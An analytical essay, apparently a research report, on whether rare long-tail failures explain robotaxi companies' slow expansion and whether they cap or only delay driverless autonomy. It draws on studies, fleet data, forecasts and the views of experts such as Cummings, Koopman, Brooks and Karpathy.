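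The team also tested whether better prediction led to better driving. After a short period of extra training, the models controlled a car in 30-second simulations chosen to be varied and interesting. A run failed if the car collided or travelled much farther or less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute increased, again towards a constant. This is encouraging because several earlier studies had found little connection between prediction scores and driving performance.

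The study provides less evidence about rare failures, because it counts a hesitant car and a collision each as one failure and its main results do not separate the rarest scenes from the rest. The largest training budget was only a little more than 100 times the smallest, a range the researchers consider too narrow to establish how driving failures will fall at larger scales.

Their results on data fit the idea that rare events are hard to learn. For a given training budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed more examples. The researchers suggest this is partly because so much driving is going straight, which leaves few examples of less common behaviour. They also cite an earlier study by Zheng and others, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which adding more long-tail scenes brought large gains.

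Cars can also learn from what they see other drivers do. Ten miles of watching other road users improved predictions of the car's own movements about as much as two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. A robotaxi passes many other vehicles on each trip, so learning from them could greatly increase the supply of unusual examples. But all the data came from Waymo's cars, and other sources might be less useful.

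### Do better average scores mean fewer dangerous mistakes?

A model's average error can fall while its rare failures get worse. Xu and colleagues found that hard scenes made up 0.03 percent of the driving in Waymo's logs. Suppose a model's error in those scenes is ten times its error elsewhere. If the error elsewhere falls by 1 percent and the error in hard scenes doubles, the average still falls. Researchers therefore need to test the hard scenes separately.

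Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset tests planners on rare driving situations. A planner receives camera images and proposes a path for the next five seconds. One standard score is the average distance, in metres, between that path and the one a human driver took. The other, the rater feedback score, is based on people's ratings of different possible paths through the scene.

Planners now do well on both rater scores and average error. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that their own planner, VMA, leads the official benchmark with a rater score of 8.06 out of 10 and an average error of 2.61 metres. They then tested whether such scores are a good guide to safety.

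The FluidTest method compares a planner's path with the human driver's in the same scene. Annotators judge whether the planner's path poses any threat that the human's did not. AI agents then sort the threats into 32 categories derived from California's driver handbook, and people decide doubtful cases. The study covered 151 scenes, after the researchers removed those with obviously uncertain futures, trivial driving or badly calibrated cameras.

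| Planner | Average error (metres) | Paths that added a threat | Paths that added a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 | 51% | 9% |

The planner with the lowest average error added the most threats. With only three planners, whose average errors differ by just 18 centimetres, that ranking could easily be a coincidence. Within a single planner's results, larger errors tended to go with more threats, so the measure is of some use. But average error ignores direction, and a path that is a metre too close to a cyclist is much worse than one that is a metre too far away.

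Even in the 10 percent of cases with the highest rater scores, about 40 percent of the paths added a threat. One reason is that raters scored only a few paths in each scene, while a planner can propose many others.

These figures do not mean that robotaxis would behave dangerously in half of all unusual scenes, because the planners are research systems without a commercial robotaxi's other safeguards. The researchers also tested their own reconstruction of Poutine, and annotators were told to mark any plausible threat, including ones that might arise later. The most common category was poor-quality driving, which affected about 30 percent of paths.

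FluidTest also lacks a human baseline. It uses the recorded driver's path as the standard, so that driver can't be scored as adding a threat. A second competent driver might have taken a different path, which annotators would sometimes have marked as threatening. Scoring a second driver's paths in the same way would show how much of the 51 to 65 percent comes from bad planning and how much comes from the strictness of the method.

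The planners tended to have trouble in the same scenes. The sets of scenes in which they added threats overlapped by 73 percent. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 40 percent, because each set included more than half of all scenes. Switching designs may therefore remove fewer hard cases than the differences in their scores suggest.

### Models that reason about the scene

Reasoning models might handle unfamiliar scenes without needing examples of each one. Nvidia's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo 1.5 produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds and a written explanation. *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, reportedly generalised better in long-tail conditions.

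Slow responses are an obvious problem. When Pal ran a compressed version of Alpamayo 1.5 on a consumer graphics card, it typically took about 11 seconds to respond. By then its plan would have been out of date, and a car going 30 mph would have travelled about 480 feet. Better hardware would shorten the delay, but a car would still need a faster system to control it from moment to moment.

Pal lets a conventional planner drive and check the possible manoeuvres, while Alpamayo chooses among those that pass. In 36 simulated episodes, the car followed the default option of staying in its lane 91 percent of the time and spent 23 percent of the time waiting for a plan to get unstuck. A veto meant to block unsafe requests never operated, because the software had already converted each request into an approved option. Pal reports these problems and plans to fix them. The test was too early to show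 whether reasoning made the car safer.

HERMES uses a large model to describe the hazards in a scene and recommend a general approach, and a smaller model to plan the path using that advice. Tang and colleagues report that it outperformed recent alternatives on WOD-E2E. But they prepared the advice in advance, so while the experiment shows that good advice helps a planner, it doesn't show that a car could get the advice in time to use it.

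Reasoning models also have to recognise danger. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT 5.4-Mini whether planners' paths added threats, and it found only 8 percent of the real ones. After training on human labels, a small open model did much better and got 83 percent of its answers right, though that test included at most about 15 scenes. Larger models may need less of this training, but in this case general knowledge did not make up for a lack of labelled examples, which are scarce for rare events.

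### How fast has driving improved?

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks progress using the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes successfully half the time. In 2025, METR found that the horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every seven months. That July, it compared other fields and found that the horizon for driving had been doubling only about every 20 months.

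The driving data came from Tesla's supervised driver assistance, so they are a weak proxy for robotaxis. Owners take over for many reasons, including impatience and caution, and those who record their trips are not a random sample. Takeovers are also much more frequent than crashes, so the trend mostly reflects ordinary difficulties.

The time horizon also has a different meaning in driving. A two-hour software task is usually harder than a ten-minute one, but a two-hour drive mainly provides more chances to fail than a ten-minute drive. If takeovers happen at a steady rate h, the chance of driving for time t without one is e^(−ht), and the horizon is ln 2/h. Doubling the horizon therefore means halving the takeover rate. At METR's pace, reducing the rate tenfold would take about five and a half years.

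A heavy tail of hazards can produce a similar pace if the fleet grows quickly enough. Waymo's cumulative rider-only miles rose from roughly 50 million in late 2024 to 271 million in June 2026, nearly tripling each year. If hazard probabilities are proportional to 1/i², that growth would cut first-time hazards per mile by about 40 percent a year. The improvement would look steady as long as mileage kept multiplying. If the fleet stopped growing, each further halving would take four times as many miles and four times as long as the one before.

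## How much of the slow expansion is due to rare failures?

Between 2015 and 2020, many people building self-driving cars predicted dates by which driverless service would be widespread, and almost all of those dates passed without it. The usual explanation is the long tail of rare failures, but robotaxi companies also needed permits, depots, affordable cars and years of funding. A shortage of any of these could have slowed expansion even if the software was good.

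### The forecasts

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, wanted his 11-year-old son not to need a driving licence in four and a half years | In late 2019, most of Waymo's few riders near Phoenix still had a safety driver |
| 2016 | Ford planned a high-volume driverless car for ride-hailing in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
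| 2016 | Lyft's co-founder John Zimmer expected most Lyft rides to be self-driving by 2021 | Almost none were |
| 2017 | GM planned large-scale robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |
| 2018 | Waymo announced up to 20,000 Jaguar robotaxis, enough for a million trips a day, by about 2022 | Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| 2018 | The roboticist Rodney Brooks expected no driverless taxis with a free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this across San Francisco in 2024 |
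| 2019 | Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla first carried paying passengers in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car |

Most of these forecasters were raising money or selling a product, so they had reasons to be optimistic. Brooks, a sceptic, was too pessimistic, though he could object that a robotaxi sometimes stops a short walk from the address. Analysts could be as optimistic as executives. In 2017 the think tank RethinkX predicted that fleets of driverless cars would provide 95 percent of American passenger miles by 2030. Waymo now drives about 200 million miles a year, less than 0.01 percent of the miles Americans drive.

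Waymo's 2018 forecast is the easiest to check because the company has set the same target again, for the end of 2027. If Waymo meets it then, it will be about five years late. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company plans to pay for the cars partly with $5 billion of new debt.

### Slow until about 2023

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix's suburbs |
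| August 2022 | Apollo Go starts paid driverless rides in Wuhan |
| January 2023 | Waymo passes 1 million rider-only miles |
| Late 2024 | Waymo reaches roughly 50 million |
| November 2025 | Apollo Go reaches 17 million rides |
| End of 2025 | WeRide and Uber have more than 100 robotaxis in Abu Dhabi |
| June 2026 | Waymo reaches 271 million rider-only miles |
| July 2026 | WeRide's fleet exceeds 1,800 vehicles; Apollo Go starts road tests in London |
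| September 2026 | Pony.ai has 2,768 robotaxis and starts driverless trials in Zagreb; Tesla passes 1 million miles without a monitor |
| October 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars in 15 American areas; Apollo Go is present in 30 cities |

Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and it took about 14 years to reach the first million rider-only miles, which Waymo announced in *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. By October 2026 the company was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace it drives a million miles in less than two days. Its fleet has grown about tenfold in under three years, from the 444 cars in its first recall to the 4,488 in its latest.

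"Slow" therefore describes the first decade much better than the last two years, though growth was less impressive in 2026. Waymo's three latest mileage totals, of 170, 220 and 271 million, are about 50 million miles apart, so its driving held steady rather than accelerating. Stumpf reported that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year, which would have required adding about 3,500 in the six weeks after its November recall.

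Apollo Go's distance total is harder to compare with Waymo's because it includes driving with a person supervising. Its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres (242 million miles) by the end of October, including 34 million kilometres in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's results. The fully driverless share was a little over two-thirds, according to figures in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Apollo Go's 17 million rides, reported by Deng and He (2026) in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, are better evidence that it runs a real transport service.

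Counting cities also exaggerates the spread of robotaxis. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix (cited in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). These three areas have about 70 percent of the fleet, while Denver and San Antonio have only dozens of cars each. Apollo Go's 30 cities include both London, where it is still testing, and Dubai, where it runs a driverless commercial service and doubled its fleet in the third quarter.

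Europe is several years behind. Apollo Go has started tests in London, as TechNode reported in *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026). Pony.ai and its partners plan to put more than 2,000 cars in five European cities, according to 每经网's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026). So far the company has only a small service in Zagreb, where invited passengers have been able to ride without a driver since September.

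### Money, cars and customers

A lack of money held the Chinese companies back for years. In 2022, the day before a large reorganisation, Pony.ai's chief executive told staff that the company's main goal was to "survive", according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), an article on the company's growth. Trucks kept revenue coming in, earning Pony.ai $40 million in 2024, compared with $7 million from robotaxis.

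Cheaper cars then made larger fleets affordable. Baidu's sixth-generation robotaxi costs about 205,000 yuan ($28,000), 60 percent less than the previous generation, and Pony.ai cut the cost of its sensors and computers by 70 percent. In August 2025, Baidu said that a robotaxi in Wuhan earned enough to cover its own running costs, which exclude research and head-office costs. Pony.ai makes a similar claim for its cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, but it still had an operating loss of $69 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to its financial results, *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

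Capital and software are hard to separate as causes of the slow expansion. Investors lost patience partly because the cars were not ready, and companies with less money had fewer engineers to make them ready. Cost alone also explains the differences between companies poorly. Waymo has the largest American fleet despite using expensive cars, while Tesla, which builds cheap ones, has driven far less without a person inside.

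Robotaxi companies have to set up local operations in each new city. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), on whether Baidu's Wuhan business can spread across China, argues that the software and cars can move to a new city but the depots, charging, repair crews, permits and customers cannot. It also warns that extra cars eventually take rides from the existing ones instead of attracting new passengers.

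Waymo may have had this problem in California. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the state's data for the third quarter of 2026. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles there, 18 percent more than in the previous quarter, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. Its cars had no passenger aboard for nearly half of those miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, cars may have been preparing for new areas, or the summer's freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. If limited demand was the main reason, better software would not have filled the cars.

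Remote staff add to the cost of growth but probably don't limit it. The same data show 161,824 stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car, or 4.9 per thousand miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If that rate holds everywhere, the whole fleet makes about 2,700 such stops a day. The 70 or so agents Waymo had on duty early in the year would each handle fewer than two an hour, along with any requests that don't stop the car. A fleet five times larger would need several times as many agents, which Waymo could hire. The unchanged rate is still worth watching, because the cars should need less help per mile if their software is learning to handle more situations alone.

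### Liability and trust

Insurance prices should reflect the risk of ordinary accident claims. Pony.ai pays about 40 percent as much to insure one of its newest robotaxis as it would for a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025, so liability for everyday crashes is unlikely to be slowing its expansion. Insurance does not cover the loss of a permit or of a parent company's support, which led to Cruise's closure.

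The Cruise crash did little lasting damage to Waymo, even though Waymo operated in the same city under the same regulators, and the same public had read about the Cruise car dragging a pedestrian. Waymo kept its permits, and its total mileage grew nearly fortyfold between December 2023 and June 2026. Californians took a record 1.53 million Waymo rides in September 2026.

Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi riders in China and found that low fares and curiosity had attracted most of them. Some felt safer than with a human driver, while others worried about having no control. Riders' complaints included overly cautious driving and fixed pick-up points. But all 18 were in their twenties or just under, and all had already chosen to ride, so we can't use the study to estimate how many people avoid robotaxis out of fear.

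### When the rules change and the software does not

Permits have delayed some services. Hubbard describes how California's transport regulator approved Waymo's expansion into San Diego and other areas in mid-August 2026. At the start of September, Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that service had opened in San Diego, Denver and Tampa. Waymo could hardly have made its software ready for San Diego in two weeks, so it was probably already waiting for the permit. But it may have timed its preparations to match the expected approval, in which case the permit delayed the service less than it seems.

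Legal permission alone is not enough for driverless services to expand. Deng and He note that Germany has allowed driverless cars in approved areas since 2021. Yet Pony.ai describes its Zagreb trial, five years later, as the first in Europe to carry invited passengers without a driver.

A failure in China in 2026 provided a cleaner test of how much rare failures slow expansion. On the evening of 31 March, between 80 and 100 Apollo Go cars stopped on main roads in Wuhan, according to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Other vehicles rear-ended several of them, and one passenger waited almost two hours on an elevated road. The cars had reportedly lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a programmed stop. As of early September, Baidu had not published the cause.

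The government responded by suspending new licences for the whole industry. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that three agencies had called in officials from cities with robotaxis and asked for safety reviews. No company could add cars, start a trial or enter another city, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. Authorisations resumed in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026).

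Pony.ai and WeRide had not caused the outage, and their software was no worse in April than in March, so the freeze slowed them for reasons unrelated to how well their own cars drove. But a rare failure set off the freeze, and one company's mistake can delay all the others, so politics and rare failures are not really rival explanations.

The failure also wasn't what people usually mean by the long tail, because the streets of Wuhan were normal that evening and any engineer could have foreseen that a car might lose its connection. A draft national standard, finished in June, would require driving software to handle a lost connection without remote help. Apollo Go's service is returning slowly. Riders could hail cars in some outer districts from August, but in November local officials were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return.

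### Tesla and Waymo

Unlike Waymo, Tesla builds its robotaxis in its own factories, and they rely on cameras without the lidar that Waymo also uses. Tesla has removed safety monitors only in Texas and Florida, where the permit process is lighter than in California. Fort Worth became its seventh city without monitors on 2 November 2026, and its first new one in about three months, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026).

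Waymo operates in the other six: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The two companies face the same state laws, weather and roads there, and neither is short of money. Tesla also has the advantage of cheap cars. Yet *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without monitors by late July and just over a million by 3 September. Even at its faster summer pace, Tesla drove somewhat more than 100,000 miles a week, about 3 percent of Waymo's pace.

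Software readiness probably explains more of the difference than permits or vehicle costs do. Texas did not require a person in the car, but Tesla kept monitors in much of its Austin fleet for over a year. Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August 2026 that the monitors seemed to be gone. A monitor costs about as much as a taxi driver, so a company has a strong reason to remove monitors once it no longer needs them.

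Comparing Tesla with Waymo cannot show whether cameras slowed Tesla's expansion, because Tesla also has different software and started its service years later. Even with lidar, Waymo took 22 months to open driverless rides to the public near Phoenix after launching a paid service there in December 2018. By that measure, Tesla was not unusually slow.

The crash reports add little evidence so far. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than its mileage, and counts five cases in which remote operators intervened. Both are worrying if true, but the numbers are small and Tesla publishes too little mileage data to check the trend.

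### Why a good company might also grow slowly

Slow expansion is weak evidence that software fails in unfamiliar situations, because a company afraid of one terrible crash will expand slowly even if its software is good. Any fleet may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. The expected number of serious failures before engineers fix it is

H = r × M × T

where r is how often the flaw causes harm per mile, M is the miles the fleet drives each week and T is the number of weeks until a repair. Suppose a flaw causes a serious injury once every 10 million miles, the more frequent end of Cruise's estimate for its own, and a repair takes eight weeks, as Waymo's first school-bus update did. A fleet that drives 400,000 miles a week would expect 0.3 serious injuries before the repair. At four million miles a week, it would expect about three.

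A careful company therefore has good reason to find as many flaws as it can while its fleet is small, and this validation takes time whether or not it turns up a problem. The company would do this even if its cars were already much safer than human drivers, since one crash can put it out of business.

Slow expansion is weak evidence of serious long-tail problems. Suppose a company with such problems would expand slowly 95 percent of the time, and a company with good software would do so 80 percent of the time out of caution. Someone who thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of serious problems only from 50 to 54 percent after seeing slow expansion.

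Keeping a safety supervisor when the law does not require one is much stronger evidence. If the troubled company would do so 80 percent of the time and the good company 20 percent, the same person should go from even odds to 80 percent confidence that the company is the troubled one. These percentages are invented, but the reasoning holds whenever good companies rarely make the choice. Supervisors in London are weaker evidence, because a company testing there may need them to satisfy the authorities.

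Withdrawals are also informative when a company chooses them. Popa (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that Waymo paused driving on freeways outside California in November. Waymo made that decision itself. It may have wanted to reassure California, but the simplest explanation is that it did not trust its cars to stay out of closed lanes.

### What held robotaxis back, and when

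This kind of evidence suggests that software was the main cause of delay before 2020. Arizona allowed driverless cars, Alphabet had plenty of money and Waymo had hundreds of minivans, yet most of its passengers there still rode with a safety driver. But much of the first decade's delay probably came from the difficulty of getting the software to drive competently in ordinary traffic, rather than from rare failures. Press reports from 2018 described Waymo's cars struggling with left turns across traffic and with merging, which drivers do every day.

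Rare failures matter more now that the cars can handle ordinary streets, but they mostly restrict where robotaxis go. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and some flood-prone roads because of them, while it continued to launch service in other cities. In the summer of 2026, its collisions per mile in California, including minor contact, fell by about 40 percent from the previous quarter, yet it gave fewer rides. On streets where Waymo's cars already drive well, permits, depots and rider demand now probably limit the pace of expansion more than unsolved edge cases do.

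## Do rare failures cap autonomy or only delay it?

Robotaxi companies and their critics largely agree that cars will keep encountering situations nobody prepared them for. In Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, calls it impossible to find every edge case on the road. The companies and critics disagree about whether such situations cap autonomy, delay it, or only limit where cars can drive alone.

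### The argument for a cap

1. New kinds of situation never run out.
2. Software that learns from examples does not reason reliably about situations unlike those examples.
3. In some of these situations, a wrong response could kill someone.
4. Therefore driverless cars will never be safe enough to go everywhere people drive without human help.

Rare failures do not necessarily cap autonomy, because new hazards can keep appearing forever while the chance of meeting one on any given mile keeps falling, as in the heavy-tail case. A sceptic also has to show that the rate of grave mistakes will stop falling while it is still above the level people accept. The claim that the software cannot reason about anything new matters most here, because such software improves only as fast as engineers collect examples.

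The best-known sceptics make different versions of this argument. In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked in 2023 whether engineers should develop new methods for an "endless array of edge cases". He expects more unanticipated outliers in more complicated domains. But his question about new methods implies a limit on one family of techniques, which a different design might escape. Waymo could reply that its design is already different, because a separate layer of its software checks every path the main models generate against physical limits and traffic laws.

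Missy Cummings, a roboticist at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that neural networks lack judgement under uncertainty. Her example was a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although that car was going too fast to do so, and the two collided.

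In her newest statement, Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she says that no car today truly drives itself, because remote operators are "babysitting" them all. She also argues that neural networks are unpredictable because they can give different answers to the same question. That argument is weaker when applied to driving. Chatbots vary their answers largely because developers have them choose words partly at random, and a car's planner doesn't have to do that. Her earlier point, that a car may behave differently on the same road when the sun is at another angle, is harder to rebut.

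Cummings also wrote in 2023 that language models could not cope with missing information, a claim that now looks much too sweeping. Waymo uses models that combine vision and language to reason about scenes, and Thirumalai says they help, for example, when a police officer is giving hand signals at a collision. Less than three months after his post, Waymo recalled its cars because they did not always stay stopped for an officer's signals. However capable these models are in general, a car has to apply that ability every time it is needed in traffic.

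Koopman has moved towards the view that rare failures cap autonomy. In 2018 he argued only that a heavy tail of rare events *could* defeat the approach of driving until something fails and then fixing it. He now thinks the industry probably won't solve this problem in the foreseeable future, and that companies have in effect admitted defeat by relying on remote assistants. But he doesn't expect robotaxi services to fail, because he thinks remote assistance may make them acceptably safe.

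Brooks, usually counted among the sceptics, mostly makes forecasts about timing. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) writes that Waymo "looks to have a shot at succeeding". He expects that no driverless taxi service will cover every street of New York's Greenwich Village before 2035. That forecast is consistent with such a service never arriving, but someone who thinks rare failures only delay autonomy might also make it.

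### The argument for delay

1. Each further "nine" of reliability takes a finite amount of work.
2. Companies can afford to keep doing the work.
3. People will accept a finite number of nines.
4. Therefore unrestricted driverless service will arrive, though perhaps very late.

A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, and one that works 99 percent has two, so each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every nine takes the same amount of work. He had a perfect ride in an early Waymo demonstration around 2014 and thought the product was nearly ready. He now thinks a demonstration like that shows only the first nine. He roughly estimates that his team gained two or three more in his five years at Tesla.

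That works out to about one nine every two years. METR's slower trend for Tesla's driver assistance implies five and a half years.

According to *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, Summify's machine-written summary of a 2026 talk, Waymo's co-chief executive said that each additional nine of reliability (going from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) takes about ten times as much effort as the one before. Later nines also require new designs, such as redundant systems and several layers of fallback.

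The two rules are compatible if a company's effort keeps multiplying. Between late 2024 and June 2026, Waymo's total mileage grew fast enough to increase tenfold in a little over two years. If each nine needs ten times as many miles, Waymo would gain one about every two years at that growth rate, which looks like the steady progress Karpathy describes. But Waymo's driving levelled off in 2026 at about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would take about 12 years to reach ten times its June total.

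Under Dolgov's rule, a delay can become a cap if nobody will pay for the next nine of reliability. This would happen sooner if hazards had a heavy tail, because each nine would take even more miles.

Waymo hopes to avoid much of this driving through simulation. Thirumalai writes that Waymo's software for spotting bad driving examines tens of billions of simulated miles as well as real ones. In Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026), Koopman objects that this is "AI talking to AI" and asks where the ground truth is. Cummings predicts that using simulated data to both build and validate these systems will lead to deaths.

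Waymo answered them with its crash record over 127 million miles. The record is good evidence that its methods work overall, but poor evidence about the tornadoes and wandering elephants that Waymo says it can simulate. Waabi, another developer, tests its simulation more directly by comparing how its software drives there and in the real world, and reports a realism score of 99.7 percent. But this comparison needs a real version of each scene, so it can't cover events that nobody has staged or recorded.

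None of these people promises a sudden breakthrough. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Thirumalai's view that safe deployment takes more than better AI. Dolgov told Michigan Engineering (2025) that advances in AI would gradually widen the operational design domain, and that the real challenge was building confidence that the cars could handle any situation. Electrek (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying in June 2025 that self-driving was "definitely going to succeed". A few months later he told Patel that it was "not even near done", and both statements could be true.

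### Autonomy within limits

1. Engineers can identify conditions in which the software drives well.
2. In other conditions, the car stays away, stops safely or gets competent help.
3. Within its limits, the car crashes less than human drivers do.
4. Therefore a robotaxi service can deserve trust indefinitely, even if its cars never manage unrestricted driving alone.

On this view, rare failures limit how widely cars can operate unsupervised, but safety can keep improving within that limit. Several sceptics want something close to this. Marcus approves of airliners in which an autopilot does most of the flying with a human crew aboard. Cummings opposes a ban on driverless cars but wants regulators to set their operating boundaries. Koopman describes today's robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human driver, and asks whether it can be safe enough with few enough staff to make money.

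Tighter limits can also reduce the need for help. Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that his company's warehouse robots have no remote operators. They work in buildings where any employee can grab a robot and redirect it, which is much harder to arrange on a public street.

The premise about what happens outside the limits is the most doubtful. Koopman lists four conditions for helping a car successfully: the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have the time and controls to act, and rarely make mistakes. Waymo's service has failed on at least three of these. Some cars didn't recognise freeway construction zones, so nothing prompted them to request help. Others waited too long for answers during the San Francisco blackout, and one got a wrong answer about a school bus.

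Brooks saw a milder failure outside his house in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out beyond the truck, and an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze past. Brooks walked towards the car until it backed up, but it tried twice more before it turned around. He infers that a remote assistant redirected it. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned around.

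If driving software often misjudges its own limits, this position has the same trouble with unfamiliar scenes as the delay claim. But it requires less of the software, because a car doesn't have to understand a strange scene to slow down for it. Koopman once slowed for a dog in the road because something about the scene felt wrong. He noticed only after slowing that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash he couldn't see. He would have snagged the leash if he had driven on.

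### Predictions and the record

The three positions overlap a good deal but lead to different predictions about safety, range and independence from human help. Few people who hold them have stated predictions this explicitly, so the table shows what each position implies.

| | Cap | Delay | Autonomy within limits | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average safety | Strange failures keep crash rates near or above the human level | Crash rates fall below the human level and keep falling | Crash rates are below the human level inside the limits | Waymo has 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark; the comparison for deaths is unsettled |
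| Range | Growth stalls or reverses in harder conditions | Restrictions disappear one by one, with setbacks | Cars reach more places, but some conditions stay off limits | Waymo went from five areas to about 15 in a year, but twice opened freeways to the public and withdrew |
| Independence | The need for help stops falling | The need for help falls towards zero | Help continues at a bearable cost | Waymo's assisted stops in California held at 4.9 per thousand miles over two quarters |

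The crash record is strong evidence against a cap on average safety, at least for injuries on the kinds of street where Waymo drives. In 2023 Cummings wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. In the small sample that Teoh and colleagues later studied, Waymo's cars seemed to have a lower rate than human drivers. Cummings was writing about several companies, so Waymo may have been better than the rest. The crash record doesn't show whether rare failures only delay full autonomy or keep it within limits, since we would expect good crash rates on familiar streets in either case.

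Brooks made the clearest forecast about range, predicting in 2018 that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. In mid-2026 he called the forecast safe, because he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of the year and could not see it reaching 50 in 2027. Waymo was in about 15 by October. If it tripled that number again in 2027, it would be in 45, so the forecast will probably hold, but by a much smaller margin than he expected.

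More rides don't necessarily mean that the cars can handle a wider range of conditions. Training Data's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026) reports that half of Waymo's first 20 million driverless rides took place in the seven months before May 2026, but many of them could have been on streets where the cars already drove. The Star reported in August that, as the fleet spread, its cars kept encountering unexpected situations they had no set response for, which all three positions predict.

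Waymo's performance on freeways and in winter weather will be more informative. A lasting return to freeways would favour the claim that rare failures only delay autonomy, while a third withdrawal would suggest a limit that repairs are not removing. A reader of Marcus's newsletter quotes him as objecting that Waymo ran in a few extremely well-mapped cities with mostly good weather. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, so if it lets its cars drive in snow, their performance will soon test the objection about weather.

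How often the cars need human help would best distinguish the positions, but this measure has the least public data. Brooks calls the rate of human intervention the key metric because it will determine whether robotaxis make money. Karpathy agrees with the sceptics that companies still rely on people but have moved them out of sight. Waymo says its cars make fewer requests for help per mile, but it hasn't published the figures. California's figures were equal for two quarters, which is too short a period to show that the rate can't fall further.

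For now, the record best fits the view that autonomy will work only within limits. Waymo's cars are safe on average, but they still need people, and they work in more cities but on fewer kinds of road. This view fits best partly because it is a less risky prediction than the alternatives. It holds that the present limits will last, so it would fit the record today even if rare failures turned out only to delay autonomy.

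### Claims without deadlines

The claim that rare failures cap autonomy can't be refuted unless it specifies a date or threshold, because its defenders can attribute every success to easy conditions and treat every failure as confirmation. Koopman's definition of an edge case adds to the problem by including any situation in which a car makes a mistake without an equipment fault. Edge cases then cause all such mistakes by definition, even when the car has misread something common.

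In *As AI enteres the real world*, Sullivan (2026) uses Waymo's construction-zone recall to argue that AI is about to plateau, but also notes that construction is not rare on highways. If so, the recall is better evidence of poor preparation than of endless new situations. It could still support a different kind of cap on autonomy if fixes for common situations keep failing too.

Definitions can also shift. Brooks declined to count Waymo's San Francisco service against his forecast that no such service would exist before 2032, partly because remote staff help the cars. In mid-2026 he agreed to count services with remote help for his 50-city forecast, which was generous because it made that forecast easier to beat. But if he applied the same standard to the 2032 forecast, and also overlooked the inexact stopping places, Waymo would have beaten it by about eight years.

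People who think rare failures only delay autonomy have a worse record of predicting dates. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true. Karpathy would consider self-driving finished when it works at such a scale that people no longer need driving licences. He gives no date for this, so another ten years of disappointment would not prove him wrong.

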